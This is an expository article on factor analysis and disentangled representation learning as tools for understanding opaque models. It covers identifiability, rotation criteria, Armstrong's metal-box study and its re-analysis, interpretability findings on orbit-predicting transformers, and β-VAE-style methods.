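# Disentangled representations and factor analysis as ways to understand opaque models

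## Opaque models, hidden factors and the question of identifiability

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many measured variables by a smaller number of unmeasured ones, called factors. If pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry and physics, a factor analyst may explain all three marks by one hidden ability. Disentangled representation learning has much the same goal but uses neural networks, usually on images. It tries to turn each image into a short list of numbers, one for each thing that can vary in the scene. Researchers have applied both approaches to complicated data and, more recently, to the insides of complicated models. In both uses, several different sets of factors can fit the same observations equally well. The question of identifiability is whether the observations determine a single set.

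### Why a network that anyone can print is still opaque

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function (replacing every negative number with zero, for instance) and repeats this with the results. Anyone who has the model file could in theory print out every step, as Søgaard points out in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

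A neural network can have too many weights for a reader to understand it from a printout of them. A picture of a single coloured shape on a plain background, 64 pixels wide and 64 high, holds 12,288 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A network whose first layer has only 100 units needs 1,228,800 weights to connect those units to the pixels. No reader could tell from a complete printout why the network answered "red square". Comparing two printouts would also be hard, because reordering the units of a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and ten units can be ordered in more than 3.5 million ways.

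Søgaard separates two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its parameters. A thought experiment shows that these properties are different. Networks start from random weights, so by an enormous stroke of luck a network could start with exactly the weights that another reached after long training. The two would be equally inference-opaque, although only one had been trained. Factor methods describe the finished network or the data, not the training process, so only inference-opacity matters for them.

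Søgaard, who attributes inference-opacity to model size, offers as a contrast a small decision tree that anyone can read. It outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. The tree is short partly because its inputs are already "colour" and "shape". The same rule over 12,288 pixel values would be much longer, and it would first have to derive the colour from the pixels.

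### Four numbers behind 12,288

Suppose a small program draws a set of pictures. For each one, it picks a horizontal position, a vertical position, a size and a hue, and these four numbers determine the value of every pixel. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the general assumption that a process first draws values for a few hidden factors of variation and then produces the observation from them. Recovering the four numbers from the pixels would give a description that a person can follow, such as "the same shape, a little larger and further to the right".

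A *representation* is the list of numbers that a model turns an input into. The raw pixels are also a representation of a sort, but a poor one for a human reader, because moving the shape slightly can change hundreds of them. A *latent variable* is a variable in a model that has to be inferred because no instrument records it. Size is one in our example, since a model must work it out from many pixels together. A model's latent variables are not guaranteed to match the factors, which belong to the process that made the picture.

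If the shape's centre is x = 6 steps to the right of the lower left corner and y = 4 steps above it, a representation that lists x and y is (6, 4). Moving the shape one step to the right changes the representation to (7, 4). Because a change in one factor changes only one coordinate, the representation is *disentangled*. A representation that lists the sum x + y and the difference x − y would instead change from (10, 2) to (11, 3). This representation is *entangled*, because a change in one factor changes both coordinates. It still contains the same information, since half the sum of its coordinates is x and half their difference is y. A computer can easily do this conversion, but a person who wants to know what the first coordinate means has no simple answer.

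Locatello and colleagues noted that disentanglement had no widely accepted formal definition, and that the working idea was the one just given, in which each factor corresponds to one coordinate. Researchers also extend this idea to groups of coordinates, so that position, for example, may take up two coordinates as long as changes in size and colour do not affect them.

### When more data does not help

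Without the picture, suppose we have only one reading, the sum x + y, and it is 10. The shape may be at (6, 4), (1, 9) or (9.5, 0.5), and repeating the reading gives 10 every time. If the instrument were noisy, more readings would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but the data would still identify only x + y, not x or y separately.

A model is *identifiable* if different values of its hidden quantities always produce different observations, or different probability distributions of observations where chance plays a part. Unlimited data would then leave only one possible value. Researchers usually allow for harmless differences, such as whether a representation lists size before colour or gives size in pixels or millimetres. They do not count mixing size and colour in one coordinate as harmless.

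If we also observe that the difference x − y is 2, we can determine that x is 6. An assumption can also give a single exact value for x. If we assume that the shape lies on the diagonal, where x equals y, then x must be 5. This is wrong for a shape at (6, 4), but we can't detect the error from the sum, because it is 10 in both cases.

Learning methods contain assumptions of this sort, called *inductive biases*. An inductive bias is anything besides the data that makes a method prefer one solution to another, and it may lie in the network's architecture, a penalty or a prior expectation about the latent variables. A method that penalizes every coordinate it uses will prefer four coordinates to forty for our pictures, although forty could reproduce the pixels just as well. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes inductive bias as the functions that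 an algorithm tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data. Every learning method needs some such preference, because limited data always permit more than one extrapolation.

The full picture, unlike the sum, shows both x and y, but the choice between the two representations remains. A model that stores x and y can redraw every picture perfectly, and so can a model that stores x + y and x − y. Locatello and colleagues proved that an unsupervised method, which gets no labels for the factors, cannot in general make this choice without inductive biases.

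Whether factors can be identified also depends on how they vary in the data. If the program drew every large shape in red and every small one in blue, the pictures alone would give no reason to treat size and colour as two factors. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note that the same problem arises in language when sentiment and topic always change together, because a method can then recover the joint change but neither of the two separately.

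### Factors of the data and variables of the model

So far the aim has been to find the factors that produced the data. Understanding a trained network means finding the variables that the network itself uses, which can be different, though people often confuse the two aims. Suppose a network is trained on our pictures to raise an alarm for large red shapes. It could do this fairly well by counting red pixels. The count depends on both size and colour, so it is none of the four factors, but an accurate account of the network has to include it. An analyst who reported "size" and "colour" instead would be describing the program that drew the pictures rather than the network.

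Experiments with planetary orbits show the gap in real networks. Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million sequences. Its predictions for orbits outside the training data were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, with a maximum of 1). The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fit these predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of simulated systems, and none was Newton's. In three of the formulas, the force did not depend on distance. When the search was applied to a comparison model that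 received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities, it found the correct law every time.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not require the variables of the process behind the data. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the network, because the test measures how the network extrapolates after further training, not its *activations* (the values its internal units take for a given input).

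Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, did examine them. They partly attributed the earlier failure to the input format. The transformer had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate bins, and nothing at the start of training marked neighbouring bins as neighbours. They therefore trained new networks on continuous coordinates, for a single planet around a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions a network could use. Then they tested whether a weighted sum of the activations could reproduce a given physical quantity.

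| Quantity read from the activations | Network using 2 past positions | Network using 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| Parameters of the elliptical orbit | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

The data were the same, and an inductive bias, the length of the usable past, determined which variables the networks represented precisely. The network with the longer past also predicted better, so choosing the more accurate network would have meant choosing the one that represents the force less precisely. The difference is one of degree, since an R² of 0.9 is still high. It also concerns only what can be decoded from the activations. Joshi and colleagues stress that decoding a quantity from a network does not establish that the network's output depends on it.

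In this experiment, Liu and colleagues chose each orbit's eccentricity, long axis and orientation at random, then computed the path from the law of gravity. Both the randomly chosen ellipse parameters and the force could reasonably be counted among "the factors that produced the data", so the phrase needs to be defined even when the researchers wrote the simulation themselves.

Some people hope to find the factors underlying the world by studying a model, reasoning that a network that predicts well must have learned them. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, review attempts to do this in science and find mixed results. Inside models trained on protein sequences, researchers have found variables that match known binding sites. Inside models trained on the gene activity of single cells, one investigation found circuits that tracked which genes tend to be active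 together, but not the causal pathways by which genes regulate one another. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability research interprets the model rather than the world.

The opposite shortcut is to treat an explanation of the process behind the data as the ground truth for an explanation of the model. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) reports that people often argue for this, but does not fully endorse it. The orbit networks are a reason for caution. The network with the longer past represents the ellipse almost perfectly, so a correct account of it would count as a mistake if it were graded against the force.

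### Three questions for any claimed set of factors

A result can depend on what the researchers assumed. In the case of x + y = 10, the assumption that the shape lies on the diagonal fully determined x. In the orbit experiment, the decisive assumption was a setting that most readers would take for a technical detail. Such assumptions may be stated openly in a theorem or appear only in the code.

Asking what a method recovered means asking which of the two aims the result serves and how far the evidence narrows the possibilities. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for the set of hypotheses that can't be told apart with the available evidence. In the small case, the class is the line of points whose coordinates add up to 10, and the result should be reported as the whole line. For a trained network, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) frames the question as whether the model or the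 recovery procedure determines the recovered object. If a second run of the same procedure on the unchanged network returned different variables, the procedure would be at least partly responsible for them.

Disentanglement is easier to check with pictures generated by a program, because the program's author knows the position, size and colour of every shape and can compare them with the coordinates. Even then, the result depends on the measure used. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the available measures of disentanglement do not always agree. A trained network comes with no list of true factors to compare against. An analyst can check whether a coordinate rises when the shape grows, which shows a correlation, or alter the coordinate and watch the output, which shows an effect under the conditions of the test. Neither result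 shows that the coordinate belongs to the only possible set. Verbal descriptions of what a coordinate stands for need particular care. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatically written descriptions scored well even on random structure.

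## Factor analysis of 63 metal boxes

Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain scores on mental tests, but they had no known set of true abilities to check the factors against. Some of them therefore tested the method on physical objects whose make-up they already knew. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* names three such trials, with boxes, balls and cups of coffee, and treats each as a single demonstration of the method's power. In 1967, a trial with 63 imaginary metal boxes appeared to show the opposite. In 2003, two psychologists replied that the analyst was at fault and the method was sound. The dispute is about choices that the equations of factor analysis do not determine.

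### The linear factor model

The linear factor model treats every measured variable as a weighted sum of a few factors plus a remainder of its own:

x = Λf + ε

For one person or object, x is the list of p measured variables, each shifted so that its average over the population is zero. f is the list of values of the k factors, with k smaller than p. Λ (lambda) is a table with p rows and k columns. Its entry in row i and column j is a *loading*, the weight of factor j in variable i. ε (epsilon) is the list of p remainders, which cover measurement error and anything else that affects only one of the variables.

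McDonald (1967), in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, gives the standard assumptions. The factors have variance 1 and do not correlate with one another, and the remainders correlate neither with the factors nor among themselves. To find the covariances that the model implies, multiply x by its own transpose and average over the population. The products of factors and remainders average to zero, and the average of ffᵀ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This leaves

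Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Here Σ (sigma) is the p-by-p table of covariances, Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged, and Ψ (psi) is a table with the variances of the remainders on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If every measured variable has variance 1, Σ is the table of correlations. Because Ψ is zero off the diagonal, the loadings alone must account for every correlation between two different variables.

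Suppose vocabulary and reading tests load only on a first factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, and algebra and geometry tests load only on a second factor, with the same loadings. Vocabulary and reading then correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and so do algebra and geometry. Neither verbal test correlates with either mathematical test. The remainders supply the rest of each test's variance, which is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for vocabulary and algebra and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for reading and geometry.

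### Why the data leave the axes free

A *rotation* is a k-by-k matrix R for which RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Replace the loadings Λ by ΛR and the factors f by Rᵀf. Each person's predicted scores stay the same, because ΛRRᵀf = Λf, and so do the covariances:

(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

Turning the axes of the four-test example by 45 degrees gives the loadings on the right of this table.

| Test | Original loadings | Loadings after a turn of 45 degrees |
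|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 and 0 | 0.57 and −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.6 and 0 | 0.42 and −0.42 |
| Algebra | 0 and 0.8 | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 and 0.6 | 0.42 and 0.42 |

Before rounding, the new loadings still give vocabulary and reading a correlation of 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, and vocabulary and algebra a correlation of 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. The original loadings describe a verbal ability and a separate mathematical ability, whereas the new loadings describe one general ability that helps with all four tests, plus a contrast that is positive for pupils who are better at mathematics than at language. A pupil who is one standard deviation above average in both original abilities scores 1.41 on general ability and 0 on the contrast. Rotating the factors by any other angle gives another pair that fits equally well. Psychologists choosing among these pairs faced the same kind of choice as the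 one between (x, y) and (x + y, x − y).

Testing more pupils does not help, since both sets of loadings imply exactly the same correlations. If the factors and remainders are normally distributed, nothing else in the data helps either, because means and covariances completely determine a normal distribution. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, trace the formal result to a 1956 paper by Anderson and Rubin. They note that textbooks still report it but recommend rotation anyway, because rotated factors are often easier to interpret.

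### Rules for choosing a rotation

Louis Leon Thurstone, an American psychologist who helped extend factor analysis from one factor to several, proposed choosing the rotation with the most zero loadings. He called the result *simple structure*. Every variable should have at least one zero loading, and for any two factors only a few variables should load on both. In our example, the original table has four zeros among its eight loadings and the rotated one has none. Thurstone also plotted the variables for each pair of factors and trusted a solution only if the points formed two streaks along the axes. Rohe and Zeng quote his surprise at "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

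Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, turned the idea into a formula that a computer can maximize. Varimax squares the loadings, takes the variance of the squares within each column, and picks the rotation for which these variances have the largest sum:

V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ² )² ]

Here λᵢⱼ is the loading of variable i on factor j. A column adds most to V when a few of its loadings are large and the rest are near zero. For the four tests, V is about 0.145 when the factors are verbal and mathematical, which is the maximum over all rotation angles, and about 0.010 when they are a general factor and a contrast.

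Simple structure and varimax are therefore inductive biases. If the pupils' scores arose from one general ability and a contrast between verbal and mathematical ability, the correlations would be the same, and varimax would still return a verbal and a mathematical factor.

An older criterion, quartimax, can favour a different answer because it simplifies the rows of the table, each of which belongs to one test. According to Kiers's (2016) commentary on Kaiser's paper, Kaiser objected that quartimax often produces a general factor, because it does not prevent every test from loading on the same column. Kaiser also rescaled the rows to equal length, because otherwise a test with 60% of its variance explained by the factors would influence the rotation four times as much as one with 30%.

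Kaiser wanted a better justification for varimax than tidiness, so he argued that good factors should stay the same when the analyst adds or removes tests. He proved that varimax factors do so when the tests form two clean clusters. Kiers objects that the proof does not extend to more than two factors. Even for two, the proof would work equally well for any other criterion based on the variances of the columns.

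Rohe and Zeng offer a statistical defence. They start from James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that a cloud of independent variables looks the same from every angle only if the variables are normally distributed. Any other cloud has special directions that an analyst can look for. Rohe and Zeng proved that varimax, when it rotates the scores of individual cases such as people or documents, finds the true factors except for their order and sign. The proof requires the factors to be statistically independent and have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. A variable that equals zero in more than five-sixths of cases, but not all, always has heavy enough tails. Thurstone's search for zeros was therefore also a rough check that the rotation could be identified. According to *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical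 inference"* (2022), the sample size that guarantees recovery grows as the tails get closer to normal. Independent component analysis uses the same idea. In *Independent component analysis as a rotation method* (2005), Jennrich and Trendafilov used it to recover the dimensions of Thurstone's boxes.

### Three components for five quantities

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, invented Tom Swift, an operations researcher who knows factor analysis but has read no geometry, metallurgy or economics. Swift works for a metals company and has to classify 63 rectangular metal blocks. Armstrong gave the blocks random whole-number dimensions, from 1 to 4 for thickness and width and 1 to 6 for length. Width could not be smaller than thickness, nor length smaller than width. He used nine metals, including lead, tin and gold, with seven blocks of each, and took the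 metals' physical properties from a handbook.

Swift's staff make 11 measurements of each block. Six of them can be calculated by simple arithmetic from the other five, which are thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Weight, for example, is thickness × width × length × density. Armstrong knew this but Swift did not, so the exercise tests whether factor analysis can find the five quantities without that knowledge.

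Swift used principal components analysis, a relative of factor analysis that builds weighted sums of the measured variables, called *components*, to account for as much of their total variance as possible. Each component's *eigenvalue* is the amount of variance it accounts for, in units of one measured variable's variance, so the eigenvalues for 11 variables add up to 11. Three components had eigenvalues above 1 and together accounted for 90.7% of the variance. Swift kept these three, rotated them while keeping them uncorrelated, and interpreted only loadings above 0.70 in size.

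| Swift's name for the component | Measurements with loadings above 0.70, or at it |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, total edge length |
| Intensity | Density, cost per pound |
| Shortness | Length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area |

Width and thickness are different quantities, but width has no component of its own. The 90.7% figure does not show this because it counts overlapping measurements separately. Thickness affects six of the 11 measurements, so a component that closely follows thickness accounts for much of the variance.

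Armstrong also warned against treating correlated measurements as interchangeable. Surface area and volume correlated at 0.969 in these blocks, so Swift might decide that he needs only one of them, which would fail for sheet metal. A cube with edges of 2 has a surface area of 24 and a volume of 8, while a square plate 0.1 thick and about 3.37 wide has the same surface area but a volume of only 1.13.

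The next three eigenvalues were 0.55, 0.27 and 0.09. When Armstrong dropped the threshold of 1 and rotated four components, the result was much closer to the truth. One component followed thickness, one width and one length, while density and cost per pound still shared the fourth. Rotating five components did not separate density from cost, since no measurement had a loading of 0.70 on the fifth. Armstrong found the four-component version reasonable but pointed out that he already knew the answer and that Swift would have had no particular reason to prefer it.

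In a second round, Swift added nine properties of the metals, including hardness, melting point, electrical resistivity and reflectivity. Five components now accounted for almost 90% of the variance in 20 variables. Swift named them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length, and Armstrong saw "strange bedfellows" among the variables grouped together. This round is less convincing because the new properties do not derive from the original five quantities, so there is no known answer to compare the components with. Some of the groupings also make physical sense. Specific heat and molecular weight appear on one component with opposite signs, as expected from the old rule that solid elements with heavier atoms have a lower heat capacity per gram.

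### Six faults in Swift's analysis

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, argued that Armstrong had demonstrated the effects of bad technique. They discussed six faults in his analysis because many of them still appeared in published psychology studies.

Swift used principal components instead of factor analysis. A component combines the variance a variable shares with others and the variance unique to it, which the factor model puts in ε. Our vocabulary and reading tests correlate at 0.48, so the first principal component has a loading of 0.86 on each, although the loadings that generated the data are 0.8 and 0.6. Preacher and MacCallum report that components typically give loadings that are too high and correlations between factors that are too low. They also concede that the two methods agree when the remainders are small. The remainders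 are largely small for the boxes, because most measurements follow almost entirely from the others.

Swift's rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 comes from the psychometrician Louis Guttman, who proved a lower bound on the number of factors in a whole population where the model holds exactly. Swift treated this lower bound as an estimate of the number of factors and applied it to a sample.

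Armstrong also forced the components to be uncorrelated, but his method of generating the blocks makes their dimensions correlated, since a thick block cannot be narrow. Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 sets of dimensions in a similar way and found correlations of 0.60 between thickness and width, 0.37 between width and length, and 0.22 between thickness and length. Thurstone had allowed for such correlations in his box study decades earlier, reasoning that a tall box is more likely than a short one to be thick and wide.

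The cutoff of 0.70 hid loadings just below it, which made the components look more distinct than they were. It also removed total edge length from the four-component table, although edge length depends equally on all three dimensions.

Only one variable measured cost per pound. A common factor has to affect at least two variables, because the model assigns anything that affects only one to the remainder. Two variables can share a factor, but their correlation doesn't determine the loadings. For example, a correlation of 0.48 fits loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, but also two loadings of about 0.69.

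Finally, most of the measurements are not linear in the basic quantities. Volume is the product of the three dimensions, so adding one unit of thickness to a block that is 1 thick doubles its volume, but adding one unit of length to a block that is 5 long increases its volume by only a fifth. Thickness is never the largest dimension, so adding one unit to it usually changes the volume most. This is probably why volume is so closely associated with thickness in all of the analyses, even though all three dimensions have the same role in the formula.

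### The re-analysis

Swift's data no longer existed, but in 1970 the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker had used a procedure like Armstrong's to compute correlations among the same 11 measurements. Preacher and MacCallum first repeated Swift's steps on Tucker's correlations. They again got three components with nearly the same loadings, and with four components they exactly reproduced Armstrong's pattern at the 0.70 cutoff.

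They then made four changes. They fitted a factor model by least squares and chose the number of factors with two other tests. The scree test is based on the last large drop in the ordered eigenvalues, and parallel analysis retains only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those expected from random data. They replaced the uncorrelated rotation with direct quartimin, an *oblique* method, which lets factors correlate. Finally, they reported every loading. They kept the nonlinear measurements and did not add another measurement related to cost per pound.

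The analysis produced four factors: thickness, width, length, and a joint factor for density and cost per pound. The first four eigenvalues for the factor model were 6.85, 1.65, 1.08 and 0.52, the fifth was only 0.09, and both tests indicated four factors. Preacher and MacCallum also tried five. The fifth factor had only modest loadings, between 0.2 and 0.4, on volume, weight, surface area and cross-sectional area, so they rejected it as too weak to interpret.

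Since they published both analyses of Tucker's table, one can see what the new technique improved once the number of factors was already four.

| Measurement | Four uncorrelated components: loadings on thickness, width, length | Four oblique factors: loadings on thickness, width, length |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 0.96, 0.17, 0.09 | 1.06, −0.10, −0.10 |
| Width | 0.38, 0.89, 0.24 | 0.03, 1.02, −0.12 |
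| Length | 0.11, 0.13, 0.99 | −0.05, −0.08, 1.06 |
| Cross-sectional area | 0.34, 0.70, 0.61 | 0.00, 0.74, 0.36 |

Loadings above 1 are normal in an oblique solution because they are weights rather than correlations. The oblique solution improves most clearly on the uncorrelated one for cross-sectional area, which is width × length and so doesn't depend on thickness. Area's loading on thickness is 0.34 in the uncorrelated solution and zero in the oblique one. The estimated correlations between the factors are 0.65 for thickness and width, 0.57 for width and length, and 0.42 for thickness and length.

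Keeping a fourth factor mattered most, however, and Armstrong had already tried that. Readers will give the columns in his four-component table the same names as those in Preacher and MacCallum's repaired version. Their oblique factor analysis made the loadings cleaner, but they changed both the factor model and the rotation, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

### How much theory the analyst needs

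Armstrong's conclusion that "without a prespecified theory Swift has no way to evaluate his results" is too strong as far as the three dimensions are concerned. The scree test and parallel analysis are general rules that involve no geometry, and they would have led Swift to four factors. Tucker's table describes a whole population, so the re-analysis was not subject to the sampling error of 63 blocks. But Armstrong's actual sample gave the same pattern for four components, which suggests that sampling error was not a serious problem here.

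The repaired analysis does not, however, separate density from cost per pound. Density takes only nine values in the data, one for each metal, and the same is presumably true of cost. Gold is both very dense and very expensive, so the two are correlated, like size and colour in pictures where every large shape is red. Cost per pound has a loading of 0.75 on the joint factor, which leaves about 44% of its variance in the remainder. That remainder contains most of what distinguishes cost from density, and rotating the factors cannot recover it. Swift could have added the total price of each block, which depends on cost per pound as well as weight, or asked for more metals, but only if he already suspected that cost was a separate quantity.

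Volume is one of the nonlinear measurements. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of thickness, width and length, so taking logarithms would make volume fit a linear model exactly, but an analyst who does not suspect that volume is a product has little reason to do so. Armstrong asked researchers to write down in advance which transformations they would use, how many factors they expected and of what kind, and whether the factors should correlate.

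Knowing the answer also makes it easier to pick the right settings. R Documentation's *R matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes* includes a worked example with 26 scores that Thurstone computed from the dimensions of 30 real boxes. The example runs varimax first on the unscaled rows and then with a special scaling chosen to reveal the known structure.

Preacher and MacCallum met the same difficulty when they analyzed real data, the scores of 145 Illinois schoolchildren on 24 mental tests. Swift's procedure gave five components, the fifth with an eigenvalue of 1.014, just above the threshold. Theirs gave four factors, which they identified as verbal ability, speed and numerical ability, spatial ability, and memory. They judged the four-factor solution superior because its small loadings were smaller and because it resembled earlier published analyses of the same data. Neither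 reason is an independent check of the kind the boxes allowed. The first appeals to simple structure, which the rotation is designed to maximize, and the second shows agreement among analysts who used the same scores.

So Armstrong's demand for outside evidence is better supported than his claim that factor analysis cannot find the basic dimensions. A theory written down in advance can also be wrong, as his own example shows. His imagined theorist proposed that length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound are "all basic independent factors", and Armstrong considered the four-component result fairly consistent with that. But his method of generating the blocks made the three dimensions depend on one another, and the oblique analysis showed this from the correlations alone.

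## The β-VAE and its variants on images with known factors

The weighted sums of factor analysis were already wrong for the volume of a metal block, and they are much less accurate for pixels. Suppose a white square is at the left edge of one picture and the right edge of another. If a linear model stores horizontal position in one factor, its picture for the halfway position is the average of the two, with a grey square at each edge and nothing in the middle. A neural network can produce one white square in the middle because it can compute nonlinear relations between a factor and the pixels.

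The model becomes x = g(z) + ε, where x is the picture, z is the list of latent variables, ε is noise, and g is a neural network that replaces the table of loadings Λ. An analyst can no longer look up a fixed loading, because the effect of one coordinate depends on all the others. For example, moving a square to the right brightens a pixel only if the square's edge is about to reach it. An analyst can instead compute the slopes of g at one picture, which gives a table of loadings for that picture alone, or vary a coordinate and look at the resulting pictures.

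### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns g together with a second network that works in the opposite direction. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, describe the usual version. The *encoder* receives a picture x and outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each latent coordinate j. These define a normal distribution q(z|x), the *posterior*, which is narrow along the coordinates where the model places the picture precisely. The program draws a random z from the posterior, and the *decoder*, g, turns z into a prediction for every pixel. The *prior* p(z) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. The standard factor model makes the same assumptions about the means, variances and correlations of its factors.

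Training adjusts the weights of both networks to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over all pictures:

E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term, E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)], is the average log probability that the decoder gives to the original pixels. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) over values drawn from q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the normal distributions in a VAE it equals

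½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

If the encoder outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for every picture, the coordinate adds nothing to the KL term but gives the decoder only random noise. A coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds ½ (1 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) = 2.31 and places the picture quite precisely. The KL term therefore penalizes precision, and using a coordinate lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than this penalty.

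### What a larger β changes

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the price by a number β:

E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. With β = 4, the penalty for the coordinate in the example is 9.23 instead of 2.31. Higgins and colleagues derived the formula by seeking the best reconstruction subject to an upper limit on the KL term, so a higher β means a tighter limit on how much information the latent variables can carry. They expected this to force the model to find a compact description of the pictures and, because the prior's coordinates are independent, to favour independent coordinates. If the pictures came from independent factors, one coordinate per factor should then be a good solution. They presented this as a hypothesis and tested it experimentally.

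A higher β makes the model drop detail, so reconstructions get blurrier and factors that change only a few pixels may disappear. Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement first rises with β and then falls. If the capacity becomes too small to hold all the factors, the model encodes several in the same coordinate. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) proposed gradually relaxing the capacity limit during training to recover some of the lost reconstruction quality.

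The right β also depends on the data. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for simple shapes, 5 for chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They could not calculate the best value in advance, so they could either compare several values using pictures with labelled factors, or look at the results and pick the value that gave the most sensible coordinates. In both cases a person's idea of the right factors influences a method that otherwise uses no labels, much as an analyst who knows the boxes can pick a suitable scaling for varimax.

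### dSprites and latent traversals

For the comparison with known factors, Higgins and colleagues generated 737,280 black-and-white pictures of 64×64 pixels, a collection now known as dSprites. Each picture shows a heart, an oval or a square in one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs once (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280), so the factors are statistically independent. Pictures with neighbouring values of a factor differ in as few pixels as possible.

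A *latent traversal* shows what a coordinate does. The analyst encodes one picture, varies one coordinate from −3 to 3 in small steps while holding the others fixed, and decodes the resulting vector at each step. If the shape slides from left to right and nothing else changes, the coordinate represents horizontal position, at least near that picture.

Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE with ten coordinates and β = 4. One coordinate followed horizontal position, another followed vertical position and a third followed size. Two more followed orientation and behaved like the sine and cosine of the angle. Their curves repeated once per full turn for the heart, twice for the oval and four times for the square, matching each shape's symmetry. No coordinate cleanly followed shape. In the ordinary VAE, every coordinate except one mixed at least two factors.

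Traversals can expose failures, but they are poor evidence that a method works. Kim and Mnih point out that comparing methods fairly would require inspecting many traversals, from many starting pictures and many training runs, and that the verdict would still be subjective. So Higgins and colleagues also computed a score. They generated pairs of pictures that shared the value of one factor and differed at random in the others, averaged the differences between the two representations over many pairs, and trained a simple classifier to guess the shared factor. The classifier was 99% accurate with the β-VAE's representations and 62% accurate with the ordinary VAE's.

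A model can get a perfect score without encoding every factor. Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE that used only three coordinates, which encoded the two positions and size but not orientation. It still scored 100% on the four factors other than shape. When orientation was the shared factor, all three coordinates varied, so the classifier learned to predict "orientation" whenever none of them stayed constant.

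### Total correlation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, worked out why raising β does two things at once. Let q(z) be the distribution of the latent variables over the whole data set, and q(zⱼ) the distribution of coordinate j alone. The KL term, averaged over all pictures, then splits into

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

I(x; z) is the *mutual information* between pictures and latent variables, meaning how much z reveals about which picture it came from. The sum at the end measures how far each coordinate on its own is from the prior. Between them stands the *total correlation*:

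TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) = E_q(z)[log (q(z) / ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ))]

Total correlation is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each of which is 0 for half the pictures and 1 for the other half. If they always agree, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability ½, instead of the ¼ they would have if the coordinates were independent. The total correlation is then log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

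A β-VAE penalizes all three quantities, and penalizing the information about the picture makes its reconstructions blurry. Two methods from 2018 increase the penalty on total correlation alone. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the VAE objective and subtracts γ × TC(z). Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β. The two objectives are the same if γ = β − 1. Calculating total correlation exactly would require every picture at every training step, so both methods estimate it, but in different ways.

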